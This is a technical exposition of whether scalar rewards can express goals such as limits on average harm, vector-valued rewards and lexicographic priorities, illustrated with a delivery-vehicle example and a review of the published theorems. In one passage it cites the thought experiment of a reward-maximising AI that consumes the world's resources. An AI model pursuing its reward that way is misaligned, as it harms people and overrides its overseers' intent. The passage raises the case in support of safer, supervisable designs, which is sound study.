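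A reward depends on the state and the action taken, not on the probability with which the agent chose that action. A vehicle that takes Fast with probability 1/3 and one that always takes it therefore receive the same reward on a trip where both take Fast. A reward that depended on the probabilities could single out the mixture, but it would no longer be a function of only the state and action.

### Tasks that fail for other reasons

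The same fact about optimal sets explains why no reward captures the two-state task from Abel and colleagues, in which the agent must use a different action in each state. Either of the two acceptable policies could be the only optimum of some reward, but no reward makes both optimal without also making an unacceptable policy optimal. A limit on harm can prevent any reward from singling out the optimal policy, even in a problem with one state and one optimal policy. Abel and colleagues considered only deterministic policies and mention constrained problems only as a direction for further work.

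Their other two-state counterexample is less convincing because it relies on a distinction between policies that behave identically. The only acceptable policy takes the second action in the starting state, which keeps the agent there, and the first action in the other state. Another policy takes the second action in both states. Since the agent never leaves the starting state under either policy, no reward can give the two policies different returns from that state.

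Abel and colleagues prove that some tasks still can't be expressed by any scalar reward even if the designer can also choose either the discount factor or the transition probabilities.

### Five axioms

The five axioms of Bowling and colleagues give a more general diagnosis. If A and B are two probability distributions over finite histories, pA + (1 − p)B means following A with probability p and B otherwise. The axioms are:

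- Completeness: for any A and B, one is at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: A is at least as good as B exactly when pA + (1 − p)C is at least as good as pB + (1 − p)C, for every C and every p strictly between 0 and 1.
- Continuity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then for some p the gamble pA + (1 − p)C is exactly as good as B.
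- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same step t in front of A and B multiplies the difference in value between them by a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1.

The first four axioms come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. They proved that a preference satisfies these axioms exactly when each history h can be given a utility u(h) such that the better distribution always has the higher average utility. This already gives a kind of reward: when step t follows history h, the agent receives u(h followed by t) − u(h), and these rewards add up to the utility of the whole history. But the agent may need to remember everything that has happened, as Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) also point out in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*.

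The fifth axiom removes the need for memory. Bowling and colleagues prove that a preference satisfies all five axioms if and only if there are a reward r(t) and a discount γ(t), both depending only on the current step, such that

u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h)

and the preference always favours the higher average u. The discount may vary from step to step, which is more generous than the fixed γ of a standard MDP. The revised version by Bowling and colleagues comes with a formalisation of the theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

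The three kinds of failure conflict with different assumptions of the theorem. The different-actions task violates temporal γ-indifference. After the first action, the agent should prefer the second action next, and after the second action it should prefer the first. Under the axiom, an earlier step can shrink the difference between two continuations but can't reverse it. Adding memory to the state solves this problem. The task with the unreachable state conflicts with an assumption made before the axioms, that policies matter only through the histories they produce. A limit on expected cost can violate independence and continuity. These two axioms concern distributions over complete histories, so when they are violated, even a reward that depends on the entire history can't reproduce the owner's preferences.

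### How a limit breaks independence

Bowling and colleagues show this with an agent that moves left or right twice. The goal is to maximise the average of a main reward while keeping the average of a second reward at or above zero.

| History | Main reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
| LL | 1 | −1 |
| LR | 0 | −1 |
| RL | 1 | −1 |
| RR | 0 | +1 |

Let A be an equal mixture of RL and RR, and let B be LL. A averages 1/2 on the main reward and 0 on the second, so it is just within the limit. B earns 1 on the main reward but −1 on the second, which breaks the limit. A is therefore better than B.

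An equal mixture of A and RR averages 1/4 on the main reward and 1/2 on the second. An equal mixture of B and RR averages 1/2 on the main reward and 0 on the second. Both mixtures are within the limit, and the one with B earns more of the main reward, so the preference reverses. Independence rules out this reversal, because RR makes up half of both mixtures.

An expected reward can't produce such a reversal. The return of a mixture is the weighted average of the returns of its parts, so RR contributes the same amount to both sides and cancels. Hamidi and Deacon explain that a limit on an average behaves differently because adding a safe option can bring a strategy that was over the limit back within it. In the example, RR's surplus on the second reward covers B's whole shortfall but doesn't help A, which was already within the limit.

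The same reversal occurs with the delivery vehicle under the 2% limit. The owner prefers Slow to Fast because Fast causes 4% harm. But if a coin toss sends the vehicle along Slow half the time, she prefers Fast for the other half. That plan causes exactly 2% harm and earns 7, whereas always taking Slow earns 4.

### How a limit breaks continuity

The published example for continuity contains a slip, which the revised version repeats. It treats RR as the worst option and as breaking the limit, but RR earns +1 on the second reward, well within the limit. The argument works if LR replaces RR.

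Let A again be the equal mixture of RL and RR, which averages 1/2 on the main reward and 0 on the second. Let B be an equal mixture of LR and RR, which averages 0 on both. Let C be LR, which earns 0 on the main reward and −1 on the second. A is better than B because both are within the limit and A earns more, and B is better than C because C breaks the limit. Continuity then requires some p for which pA + (1 − p)C is as good as B. No such p exists. The mixture averages −(1 − p) on the second reward, so for any p below 1 it breaks the limit and is worse than B. At p = 1 it is A, which is better than B.

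A is exactly at the limit in this example, but continuity can also fail when the top-ranked policy is below the limit. Under the 2% limit, the delivery owner ranks Medium above Slow and Slow above Fast. If she mixes Fast into Medium, the average reward rises from 7 to 8 as the share of Fast goes from zero to a third. With any more Fast, the mixture breaks the limit and drops below Slow in her ranking, so no mixture is exactly as good as Slow.

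### Refutation or incoherence

Szepesvári, in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, and Hamidi and Deacon count limits on an average against Sutton's hypothesis. The same mathematics is also consistent with the opposite conclusion, that such a limit is not a coherent goal and so can't be a counterexample. Bowling and colleagues lean toward this second view when they write that constrained problems do not always respect their notion of "goals and purposes".

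The charge of incoherence rests mainly on independence, which Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh defend in the usual way. Suppose the coin has been tossed but the result is still hidden. If it landed heads, the agent gets C whatever it chose. If it landed tails, the agent gets its choice of A or B. The choice matters only if the coin landed tails, so the agent should choose as if C had never been on offer. The delivery owner doesn't choose this way. If she knew the coin had landed tails and applied her 2% limit to that trip alone, she would want Slow, but her plan sends the vehicle along Fast.

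This is the same conflict as on the busy morning, and the repair from *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* also works here. The owner raises the limit to 4% after tails, which makes her plan consistent over time. But her preference after tails now depends on what would have happened after heads, which is what the defenders of independence object to. The repair shows that an agent can violate independence without abandoning its plans halfway, but not that outcomes which can no longer occur ought to matter.

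As with the insurer's cap, offsetting is easiest to defend when the owner cares about a total, such as the number of injuries over a fleet's thousand trips. But then she can state her goal as a preference over complete histories of the fleet. For example, she might subtract a large fixed amount from the value of any history in which more than 20 people are injured. This goal differs from a 2% limit on the average, and it satisfies both independence and continuity. So where offsetting makes most sense, the limit may only be a substitute for a goal that a reward with enough memory could express.

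Continuity raises a similar doubt. Under the 2% limit, a policy with 2% harm and a reward of 8 is the best available, but one with 2.01% harm is worse than Slow. Hardly anyone believes that harm becomes different in kind at 2%. A sharp limit still makes good sense as an instruction, because an inspector can check whether a fleet exceeds it, and whoever chose the figure need not think that 2.01% is a catastrophe.

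The axioms are also open to dispute. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that anyone who writes a reward forces the goal to obey all five axioms, and should ask each time whether that is appropriate. It cites the Allais paradox, in which many people change their preference between two gambles when a part common to both changes. Abel and Ho add that the assumptions connecting rewards to preferences are one choice among several. The theorem shows which goals a reward can express, but calling the other goals incoherent requires a separate argument for the axioms.

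If goals include the instructions people give to machines, a limit on an average is a counterexample to Sutton's hypothesis, because the instruction is clear and checkable but no scalar reward reproduces it. The hypothesis survives if it covers only what a consistent agent could value for its own sake, but then a designer can't rely on it to conclude that her safety rule has an equivalent reward. An owner who is troubled by the reversals but still refuses to trade harm against reward could give avoiding harm strict priority, which violates only the continuity axiom.

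## Vector-valued rewards and the rankings one number can express

Limits and strict priorities are two of many ways to compare policies on several counts at once. A designer might also judge a policy by its worst result, or by how many targets it meets. Researchers study all these cases in one setting, the multi-objective Markov decision process. It has the states, actions, transition probabilities and discount factor of an ordinary MDP, but each action in each state earns a list of k numbers instead of one:

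**r**(s, a) = (r₁(s, a), …, r_k(s, a))

This list is a vector-valued reward. Each entry has its own expected return, so a policy π has k expected returns, J₁(π), …, J_k(π). Costs have a minus sign, so higher is always better. For the delivery vehicle, the first entry can be the value of an early delivery, and the second can be the harm in percentage points, with a minus sign. Fast then has the vector (10, −4), Medium has (7, −1) and Slow has (4, 0).

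One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on every return and better on at least one. A policy that no other policy dominates is Pareto optimal. All three routes are Pareto optimal, so this standard doesn't tell the vehicle which one to take. For that, the owner needs a rule that ranks policies by their vectors of expected returns. Skalse and Abate examine four such rules:

- Max-min: the better policy is the one whose lowest return is higher.
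- Threshold counting: each return has a target, and the better policy meets more targets.
- Constrained: policies that meet a target on one return compete on another, and any policy that misses the target ranks below them.
- Lexicographic: the first return decides, and later returns matter only after exact ties.

### Only weighted sums

Skalse and Abate's main theorem covers every rule of this kind. If some scalar reward ranks all policies as the rule does, then there are fixed weights w₁, …, w_k for which the reward

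w₁·r₁(s, a) + … + w_k·r_k(s, a)

also ranks them that way. A designer who has tried every linear weighting without success can therefore stop looking, because no cleverer function of state and action will work either.

The proof uses occupancy measures. Suppose a scalar reward r ranks policies as the rule does. The rule depends only on the k returns, so two policies with the same k returns are tied, and r must give them equal returns too. Now take a policy that uses every action with positive probability. Its occupancy measure can shift a little in any direction that the balance condition allows. If a shift leaves all k returns unchanged, it also leaves the return from r unchanged. Every expected return is linear in the occupancy measure, and a linear function that stays constant whenever k others do is a weighted sum of those k, perhaps plus a constant that doesn't affect the ranking. (The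 published proof calls the set of occupancy measures open, although it includes its own boundary. The argument needs only one point in the interior.)

The theorem depends on randomised policies. Suppose Medium had a reward of 7 and a harm of 2%, exactly halfway between Slow and Fast. An owner with a 2% limit ranks Medium first, Slow second and Fast last. A new reward of 2 for Medium, 1 for Slow and 0 for Fast reproduces this order, but no weighting of the original reward and harm does, because any weighting scores Medium halfway between the other two. A fair coin toss between Fast and Slow has the same expected reward and harm as Medium, so the owner's rule treats the two as tied. The new reward scores Medium at 2 and the coin toss at 0.5, so it no longer matches the owner's ranking once randomised policies are included.

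In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi proved a similar result about groups of people. Suppose that each member of a group, and the group as a whole, ranks gambles by expected utility, and that the group is indifferent between two gambles whenever every member is. Then the group's utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities. Skalse and Abate replace the people with rewards. They needed a new proof because an MDP can have infinitely many possible runs, and its policies can produce only some of the probability distributions over those runs.

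Harsanyi assumes that the group has an expected utility, and Skalse and Abate assume that some scalar reward fits the rule, so neither theorem shows that utilities or rewards should be added up. Someone who thinks that no amount of early delivery makes up for an injury will reject the second assumption, and Skalse and Abate's theorem then only confirms that no scalar reward fits her rule.

### How the four rules fail

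No scalar reward reproduces threshold counting in the original three-route example if the targets are a reward of at least 7 and harm of at most 2%. Fast meets only the first target and Slow only the second, so they tie. A fair coin toss between them averages a reward of 7 and a harm of 2%, which meets both targets. A scalar reward that ties Fast with Slow also ties every mixture of the two, so it can't rank the coin toss higher. A scalar reward can reproduce threshold counting only when each target is met by every policy or by none. All policies then tie, and a reward of zero is enough.

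Max-min fails in the same way. If one action earns (1, 0) and another earns (0, 1), the lowest return is 0 for either action alone and 0.5 for a coin toss between them. Skalse and Abate exempt problems where one return is never higher than any other, since the designer can then maximise that return and ignore the rest. Their statement omits another exception. If r₂ is always twice r₁, the lower of the two returns rises exactly when J₁ rises, so the first reward gives the max-min ranking by itself, even if returns can be negative and neither one is always the lower.

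Suppose the owner uses the lexicographic rule and puts avoiding harm first. Medium then ranks above the earlier mixture of one-quarter Fast and three-quarters Slow, which causes the same harm but earns less. If the vehicle replaces even a tiny share of its Medium trips with Fast, its harm rises slightly above 1% and the new policy ranks below the mixture. Under a scalar reward, a tiny change in the policy changes the return only slightly, so if Medium ranked above the mixture, the new policy would still rank above it when the share of Fast trips was small enough.

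A single reward can reproduce the lexicographic rule only if every lower priority is redundant. A lower priority is redundant if it has the same value for all policies, or if it ranks them exactly as the first priority does or in reverse, because policies that tie on the first priority then tie on it too. A single reward can also reproduce the constrained rule in the exceptional cases already described for limits, such as when every policy meets the limit.

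### Which options weights can reach

The theorem is easier to see in a diagram that plots each policy as a point, with harm on the horizontal axis and reward on the vertical. If the agent may randomise, the points fill a convex polytope, a flat-sided shape that contains the straight line between any two of its points. The polytope inherits this shape from the set of occupancy measures. In the three-route example, it is a triangle with the routes at its corners.

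Choosing weights amounts to choosing a direction and finding the point of the polytope furthest in that direction. That point is a corner, unless all the points on an edge or face tie for furthest. In the original example, Medium is the furthest point when the weights treat each percentage point of harm as equivalent to losing between 1 and 3 units of reward.

If Medium's reward drops from 7 to 5, neither of the other routes beats it on both reward and harm, since Fast causes more harm and Slow earns less. But if each point of harm subtracts λ from the score, Medium scores 5 − λ, Fast 10 − 4λ and Slow 4. Medium beats Slow only if λ is below 1 and beats Fast only if λ is above 5/3, so no value of λ ranks Medium first.

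| Price per point of harm | Fast | Medium | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 | 4.5 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 4 | 3.5 | 4 |
| 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 4 |

As the penalty for harm rises past 1.5, the best route changes from Fast to Slow, skipping Medium. Only weights that penalize early deliveries and reward harm select Medium. Yet Medium is the route an owner wants if she limits harm to 1% and does not let the vehicle choose its route at random.

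In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) cite such missed options, which they place in "concave regions" of the Pareto front (the set of best available trade-offs), as a well-known weakness of linear weights. For expected returns, such regions exist only if the agent can't randomise. If it can, choosing Fast with probability one-quarter and Slow with probability three-quarters matches Medium's expected harm and earns 5.5 on average instead of 5, so Medium is no longer Pareto optimal. How much the objection matters therefore depends on whether the owner accepts a random choice.

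### Thresholds instead of weights

The owner can single out Medium by setting two thresholds, which no fixed penalty for harm can do. If the owner accepts any route with a reward of at least 5 and harm of at most 1%, Fast is ruled out because its harm is too high, and Slow because its reward is too low. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, shows that this approach works generally for deterministic policies. Given a list of acceptable policies and a list of unacceptable ones, there is always a vector-valued reward with a threshold for each entry such that every acceptable policy meets all the thresholds and every unacceptable one misses at least one. The only condition is that no acceptable policy has the same occupancy measure as an unacceptable one, so the lists can't separate policies that differ only in states the agent never visits.

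In the proof, each threshold keeps only the occupancy measures on one side of a plane. The occupancy measures form a polytope, and each deterministic policy sits at a corner, so it can't be a mixture of other policies. A single plane can therefore separate any unacceptable policy from all the acceptable ones, which means one reward per unacceptable policy is always enough.

Miura applies this to the task from Abel and colleagues in which the agent must use a different action in each of two states. The first action earns (0, 0) and the second earns (1, −1). With γ = 0.9, the first return must be at least 2 and the second at least −8. Always taking the first action gives returns of (0, 0), which miss the first threshold, and always taking the second gives (10, −10), which miss the second. The two acceptable policies have returns between these and meet both thresholds. The second reward is only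 the negative of the first, so it adds no information about the task, but it lets the thresholds set both a floor and a ceiling on the same quantity, which maximising a single reward cannot do here.

The result doesn't extend to all randomised policies. An agent that tosses a fair coin at the start, and then always takes the first action or always the second, averages 5 and −5. It meets both thresholds even though the two policies it mixes are unacceptable. The thresholds also only sort policies into acceptable and unacceptable, without ranking them. The designer must know which policies she wants before constructing the rewards, just as she must when rewarding an agent for following a given policy. In large problems the bound on the number of rewards is extremely high, though far fewer may be enough.

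### Averages over runs and results within a run

All these rules compare expected returns. A designer might care instead about what happens in each run. If u is a function that scores a vector of totals, she can apply it in two ways:

- utility of expected returns: u( E_π[total vector] )
- expected utility of returns: E_π[ u(total vector) ]

The utility of expected returns and the expected utility are equal if u is linear, but can differ otherwise. Suppose the two entries are the daily meals of two people, and u is the smaller entry. Policy A gives four meals to one person, chosen each day by a coin toss, and none to the other. Policy B gives each person one meal every day. Under A, each person averages two meals a day, so the utility of expected returns is 2, but someone gets nothing every day, so the expected utility is 0. B scores 1 on both measures, so it ranks below A on the utility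 of expected returns and above A on expected utility.

*Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Foale and colleagues, 2024) recommends the first measure when the average over many runs matters and the second when each run matters. The choice of measure also affects what the agent has to remember. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (Vamplew and Foale, 2026) describes an agent that first receives (4, 0) or (0, 4) with equal probability and then chooses which entry gets another 4. The utility is again the smaller of the two totals. An agent that remembers what it received can always finish with (4, 4), for a utility of 4. An agent that sees only its current state chooses wrongly half the time, so its expected utility is 2.

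If only averages matter, though, an agent without memory can toss a coin for the second choice, which gives expected totals of (4, 4) and so also scores 4. Skalse and Abate suggest that no scalar reward can express max-min because the right choice depends on what the agent has already collected. That explanation fits the expected utility of each run better than it fits their theorem, which concerns expected returns. For expected returns, a policy that randomises in each state is enough.

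Someone who prefers a guaranteed reward of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing is averse to risk, and economists usually model this by applying a concave function to the total, so that each extra unit adds less. In a separate theorem about single runs, Skalse and Abate prove that, for γ of at least 1/2, a reward that depends only on the current state and action can't have this effect across all conceivable runs. If two such rewards put every run in the same order, their totals differ only by a change of scale and a constant. A designer can get around this in some environments, for instance if only one path leads to each state, so that the state determines the total so far.

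### Whether reward is enough

These results bear on a wider dispute about how much artificial intelligence can achieve by maximising a single reward. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) propose that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. A squirrel that minimises hunger needs to recognise nuts, remember where it hid them and mislead rivals. Even an agent that earns +1 for each round pebble it collects might have to learn about tides, use tools and persuade people to help. Silver and colleagues distinguish their proposal from Sutton's reward hypothesis, which concerns whether rewards can express every goal. But they say that a scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives, and they treat multi-objective learning as a special case whose solutions don't usually generalise.

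Vamplew and colleagues reply that the scalar reward is the special case, since it is a vector with one entry. They are right about the formalism, but choosing a policy also requires a rule for comparing vectors. If that rule assigns each policy a score, the agent is again maximising one number, though that number no longer has to be an expected sum of rewards. Such a score can express max-min objectives and limits on averages, but it can't express a strict priority.

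Skalse and Abate's theorem supports the claim that weighted sums leave out many goals. It does not refute *Reward is enough*, because the pebble collector might become highly intelligent even though no pebble reward expresses a limit on harm.

Vamplew and colleagues also argue from biology that no single signal combines an animal's several drives. They grant that a region of the human brain may represent different goods on a common scale, but point out that the goods' relative values change with context, so that food is worth more to a hungry animal. This is weaker evidence against a scalar reward than it looks, because a scalar reward may depend on the state, which can include hunger.

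Vamplew and colleagues' argument from safety starts with the pebble collector, which they compare to the thought experiment of an AI that consumes the world's resources to make paperclips. Keeping safety as a separate entry in a vector doesn't prevent this by itself, because an agent that adds up the entries with fixed weights behaves exactly like one with a scalar reward. Separate entries do make the agent easier to supervise, even if all its policies come from linear weightings. Vamplew and colleagues propose that an agent learn good policies for many possible trade-offs in advance. After a bad outcome, an overseer could see which trade-off led to it and switch to another policy without retraining the agent. For a self-driving car, this would also mean that engineers, who are seldom experts in ethics or law, no longer have to choose between travel time and expected injuries.

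Silver and Sutton, who wrote *Reward is enough* with two others, moved some way towards their critics in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They accept that pursuing one reward signal doesn't seem enough for a general-purpose AI that users can steer. They propose a neural network that takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment and outputs a scalar reward. If a user asks to get fitter, the reward might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The user's feedback then adjusts the network, so people can correct a bad reward before it does much damage, though Silver and Sutton don't guarantee perfect alignment.

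Such a network can do more than weight its inputs. It could subtract a large amount whenever a route's estimated risk is above 2%, which would make Medium the best route even with a reward of 5. This is consistent with Skalse and Abate's theorem, because the new reward depends on how often the vehicle takes a route that is too risky, which can't be determined from the average harm. But this penalty limits the risk of each trip rather than the average across trips. If the limit is on the average, the network faces the same obstacle as any other scalar reward, and user feedback doesn't remove it because feedback can only replace one scalar reward with another.

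In January, Kahn (2026) reported in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves* that Silver had left to found Ineffable Intelligence. Fortune (2026) reported in September that the company is committed to reaching superintelligence through reinforcement learning, which trains systems to maximise reward. Success would support the claim that reward can produce intelligence, but it would not show which goals a reward can express.

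Recent work learns vector-valued rewards from human feedback. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way to train language models, developers fit a reward to people's comparisons of outputs. *LEMUR* (2026) argues that a single reward can conflate distinct criteria, and instead learns a separate reward from each stream of feedback while training a set of policies that make different trade-offs. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) similarly attributes some cases where safety training makes a model less helpful or worse at reasoning to summing criteria into one reward. A vector can't remove the conflict if the most helpful policy is less safe, but with one, developers can see how much safety they are giving up for helpfulness, or the reverse.

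Vamplew and Foale identify a practical problem with the multi-objective approach. An agent that has to remember its past rewards must go on receiving them after training ends. A robot that learns to fold clothes in a laboratory may depend on motion capture and other special sensors to measure its rewards, and a customer's home won't have them. Vamplew and Foale suggest giving the agent a learned model that predicts the rewards. In their example, however, the model can predict only the average of (4, 0) and (0, 4), which is (2, 2), so the agent has no information about which entry to increase and its expected utility falls from 4 to 2. A different first action always leads to (3, 3), for a utility of 3. The agent should therefore train with the predicted rewards from the start, so that it learns to take this safer action.

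*Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a vector-valued reward to keep ethical trade-offs explicit. It works with the whole set of Pareto-optimal policies instead of a single score, which avoids settling on a rule for the trade-offs in advance, but the agent still needs a rule for choosing among those policies.

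## Lexicographic objectives and how they are computed

A strict priority selects among Pareto-optimal policies without weights, by ordering their vectors of expected returns as a dictionary orders words, by the first entry in which they differ. This is lexicographic order, which moral philosophers call lexical priority. For the delivery owner who puts avoiding harm first, the first entry is minus the harm in percentage points and the second is the reward. Slow has the vector (0, 4), Medium has (−1, 7) and Fast has (−4, 10). The owner therefore chooses Slow, which has the highest first entry, despite its low reward.

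### No single score gives this order

Skalse and Abate's theorem rules out any scalar reward whose expected sum ranks policies in this way. The economist Gérard Debreu published an older argument in 1954 that rules out every numerical score. Suppose a function u scores each pair of real numbers (x, y) so that a higher score always means a higher place in the lexicographic order.

1. For each x, the pair (x, 1) ranks above (x, 0), so there is a gap between the scores u(x, 0) and u(x, 1).
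2. If x′ is greater than x, then (x′, 0) ranks above (x, 1). The gap for x′ therefore lies entirely above the gap for x, and no two gaps overlap.
3. Every gap contains a rational number (a fraction of whole numbers). Since the gaps don't overlap, each contains a different one.
4. There are uncountably many values of x but only countably many rational numbers, so no such function exists.

The argument requires that the first entry can take a continuum of values, and that the second can take at least two values for each of them. The delivery vehicle meets both conditions if it can choose its route at random. Its expected harm can then be anything from 0% to 4%, and each level strictly between those limits allows more than one reward. For instance, at 2% harm it earns 8 by mixing Fast with Medium and 7 by mixing Fast with Slow.

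If the vehicle can't randomise, a single score can rank the routes correctly, because a finite list can be numbered in order. For example, Slow can score 3, Medium 2 and Fast 1. These scores would still rank some mixtures of the routes incorrectly if used as a reward.

Even when there are finitely many outcomes, a scalar reward reproduces a lexicographic order only if its values are chosen correctly. *EvoIdeator* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a system that proposes scientific ideas, and grades each idea yes or no on nine criteria, five of them primary. Multiplying the number of primary criteria met by five and adding the number of secondary criteria met would rank individual ideas lexicographically on these two counts, because the four secondary criteria together can't make up for one primary criterion. The reward in *EvoIdeator* is called "lexicographic" but follows another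 formula. It counts only the primary criteria if an idea meets at least four of them, and counts all nine criteria otherwise. If each criterion is worth 1, an idea that meets all five primary criteria earns 5, while an idea that meets three primary and all four secondary criteria earns 7, so maximising the reward favours the second idea even though it fails two primary criteria.

### Utility as a list of numbers

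Von Neumann and Morgenstern derive a single utility from four axioms, and a strict priority violates only one of them, continuity. In 1954, Melvin Hausner characterized the preferences that satisfy the other three. As Shakerinava and colleagues state his theorem, these are the preferences for which each outcome can be given a list of d numbers such that the better of two gambles is always the one whose list of averages comes higher in lexicographic order. When d is 1, this is ordinary expected utility.

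With finitely many outcomes, d never has to exceed the number of outcomes minus one, so two entries are enough for any such preference over gambles on three routes. The list may have to be infinite if there are infinitely many outcomes, for example when each is infinitely better than the one before it.

Hausner's theorem implies that an owner who accepts completeness, transitivity and independence but rejects continuity must give some objective strict priority over the others. She can't use a limit on average harm instead, because such a limit can violate independence.

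The theorem also shows which changes to the numbers preserve the ranking. The owner can shift the first entry, multiply it by a positive number, and add any multiple of it to the second entry. For example, she could subtract 100 from the reward for every point of harm, or add 100, because the second entry is used only to compare policies with equal harm. A strict priority therefore does not set any exchange rate between harm and reward, finite or infinite.

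### A disaster that nothing outweighs

Hausner's theorem doesn't say how many entries a given preference needs. Shakerinava and colleagues describe a simple case in which the answer is two. They suppose that one outcome is a disaster, and that any chance of it, however small, makes a gamble worse than every gamble that avoids it. This is their Safety First axiom. For any two safe gambles p and q and any ε greater than zero,

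ε · disaster + (1 − ε) · p is worse than q

even if p is the best of the safe gambles and q is the worst. Safe gambles satisfy all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms among themselves, so a single utility u′ ranks them.

The axiom compares a risky gamble only with a safe one, but independence extends it to two risky gambles. Suppose the disaster is harming someone. Medium then has a 1% chance of disaster and Fast has a 4% chance, and independence lets the owner cancel the 1% they share. The rest of Medium is safe, but the rest of Fast still has a 3 in 99 chance of disaster, so Medium is better. In general, the gamble with the higher probability of safety is better, and u′ determines which of two equally safe gambles is better.

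The resulting utility gives the disaster (−1, 0) and gives each safe outcome o the pair (0, u′(o)). A gamble that is safe with probability α, and averages u′ when it is safe, has the utility

(α − 1, α · u′)

If a delivery earns the figure in the table unless it harms someone, in which case it earns nothing, then the values are (−0.04, 9.6) for Fast, (−0.01, 6.93) for Medium and (0, 4) for Slow.

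To extend this to several steps, Shakerinava and colleagues add an axiom of memorylessness: whatever has happened so far either leaves the ranking of possible futures unchanged or makes all futures equally good, which means that the run is effectively over. If an event e neither ends the run nor is a disaster, and τ is what follows it, the two entries are

u₁(e followed by τ) = u₁(τ)

u₂(e followed by τ) = (1 + u₁(τ)) · r(e) + γ(e) · u₂(τ)

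The average of 1 + u₁(τ) is the probability that the rest of the run stays safe, so a reward earned now is weighted by the chance that no disaster follows. Suppose there is no discounting, and the vehicle takes Slow on its first trip and Fast on its second. The second trip has utility (−0.04, 9.6). For both trips together, the second entry is 0.96 · 4 + 9.6 = 13.44, which equals 14 multiplied by the 96% chance that both trips are safe.

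An ordinary vector-valued reward adds up each entry separately, so it would give 13.6, counting the 4 from the first trip even if the second ends in disaster. The axioms require the lower figure because they make all disasters equally bad, regardless of what came before.

They also make disasters equally bad regardless of what comes after, which is harder to accept. Once the vehicle has harmed someone, the value of the run stays at (−1, 0), so the objective does not penalize harming a second person. An owner who cares about the number of injuries should use the expected number as her first entry. The more general version of the theorem allows this, because its first entry can be any reward that accumulates over time.

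### One deterministic policy for every starting state

Shakerinava and colleagues prove that a lexicographic objective in a finite problem always has a deterministic, uniformly optimal policy, as long as each entry discounts the future. The proof goes through the priorities one at a time:

1. Consider only the first entry, which makes the problem an ordinary MDP. In each state, keep the actions that are optimal on this entry and delete the rest.
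2. Every policy that uses only the remaining actions is optimal on the first entry, so these policies differ only on later entries.
3. Treat the smaller problem as an ordinary MDP with the second entry as its reward. Keep the optimal actions again, and continue to the last entry.

Any deterministic choice among the actions left at the end is optimal from every starting state. The theorem doesn't cover Safety First as stated, because the first entry of that utility is an undiscounted probability. If every run ends within a fixed number of steps, the same argument still works when applied backwards from the last step.

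Constrained MDPs lack this property. Shakerinava and colleagues trace the difference to independence, which a strict priority satisfies. When the delivery owner set a 2% limit across quiet and busy days, the low risk on quiet days left room under the limit for the vehicle to take Fast on busy ones. If she puts avoiding harm strictly first, the vehicle takes Slow on both kinds of day. If Slow is closed one morning, it takes Medium, however many quiet days there are. Replanning each morning gives the same choices as the original plan.

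A limit of 0% would also select Slow, but if roadworks raised the harm on Slow to 0.1%, no policy would meet the limit. The strict priority would still select Slow. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) gives this as one reason to prefer priorities to limits, since a designer may want the safest possible policy without knowing in advance how safe a policy can be.

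The drawback is extreme sensitivity to small differences in the first entry. If Slow caused harm on 0.99% of trips and Medium on 1%, the vehicle would still take Slow, giving up 3 units of reward to reduce the harm rate by 0.01 percentage points. Shakerinava and colleagues concede that objectives that really can't be traded off may be uncommon in practice.

### Filtering actions by priority

The proof almost gives an algorithm. If the designer knows the transition probabilities, she can run value iteration on the first entry, repeatedly updating the estimated value of each action from the values of the states it leads to. Once the values settle, she removes the actions that are not optimal and repeats the process on the next entry with the actions that remain.

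Suppose Slow is closed, and another route, Bridge, causes 1% harm and earns 6. The lowest available harm is now 1%, so the first pass keeps Medium and Bridge and removes Fast. The second pass keeps Medium because it earns 7, more than Bridge. In 1998, Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári published a version that learns the values by trial and error and filters the actions in the same way.

Filtering is harder when the first priority depends on the worst event in a run rather than on a sum. For example, a robot that passes through ten gaps may get stuck in the tightest one, however wide the others are. Zhang, Muhammetkulyyev and colleagues (2025) show in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max–Sum Costs* that ordinary value iteration fails in this case, because the best action depends on the highest cost so far as well as the current position. They therefore include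 the highest cost so far in the state.

A second problem is that once the robot has incurred a high cost, lower-cost moves leave the maximum unchanged, so going in circles forever scores as well as reaching the goal. Zhang and colleagues prevent this by limiting the number of steps.

### Slack

Many designers want a less rigid priority. Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015), in *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, object that a strict order rules out accepting a minimal risk even for a large saving. They add slack, a tolerance within which two policies count as tied on a higher priority. The filter then keeps every action whose value is close enough to the best, and the agent uses the next priority to choose among them.

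Small losses add up when the agent makes many decisions. If each action may fall short of the best by η, the discounted total can reach

η + γη + γ²η + … = η / (1 − γ)

Wray and colleagues therefore set η = (1 − γ)δ to keep the total loss within δ. With γ = 0.9 and a total slack of 10 seconds of travel time, each decision may lose up to 1 second. This limit is cautious because it keeps the total within δ even if the agent uses all its slack at every step. The filter removes a single detour that adds 5 seconds, even though that is well within the total slack.

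Wray and colleagues tested the method in 2015 on a simulated car that can drive itself on roads with a speed limit of at least 30 miles per hour. At each step, the driver has a 0.1 probability of becoming tired. The first priority is travel time while the driver is alert, with 10 seconds of slack, and reducing fatigue once the driver is tired. On a map of part of Boston, the computed policy took direct routes with an alert driver and longer routes where the car could drive itself with a tired one.

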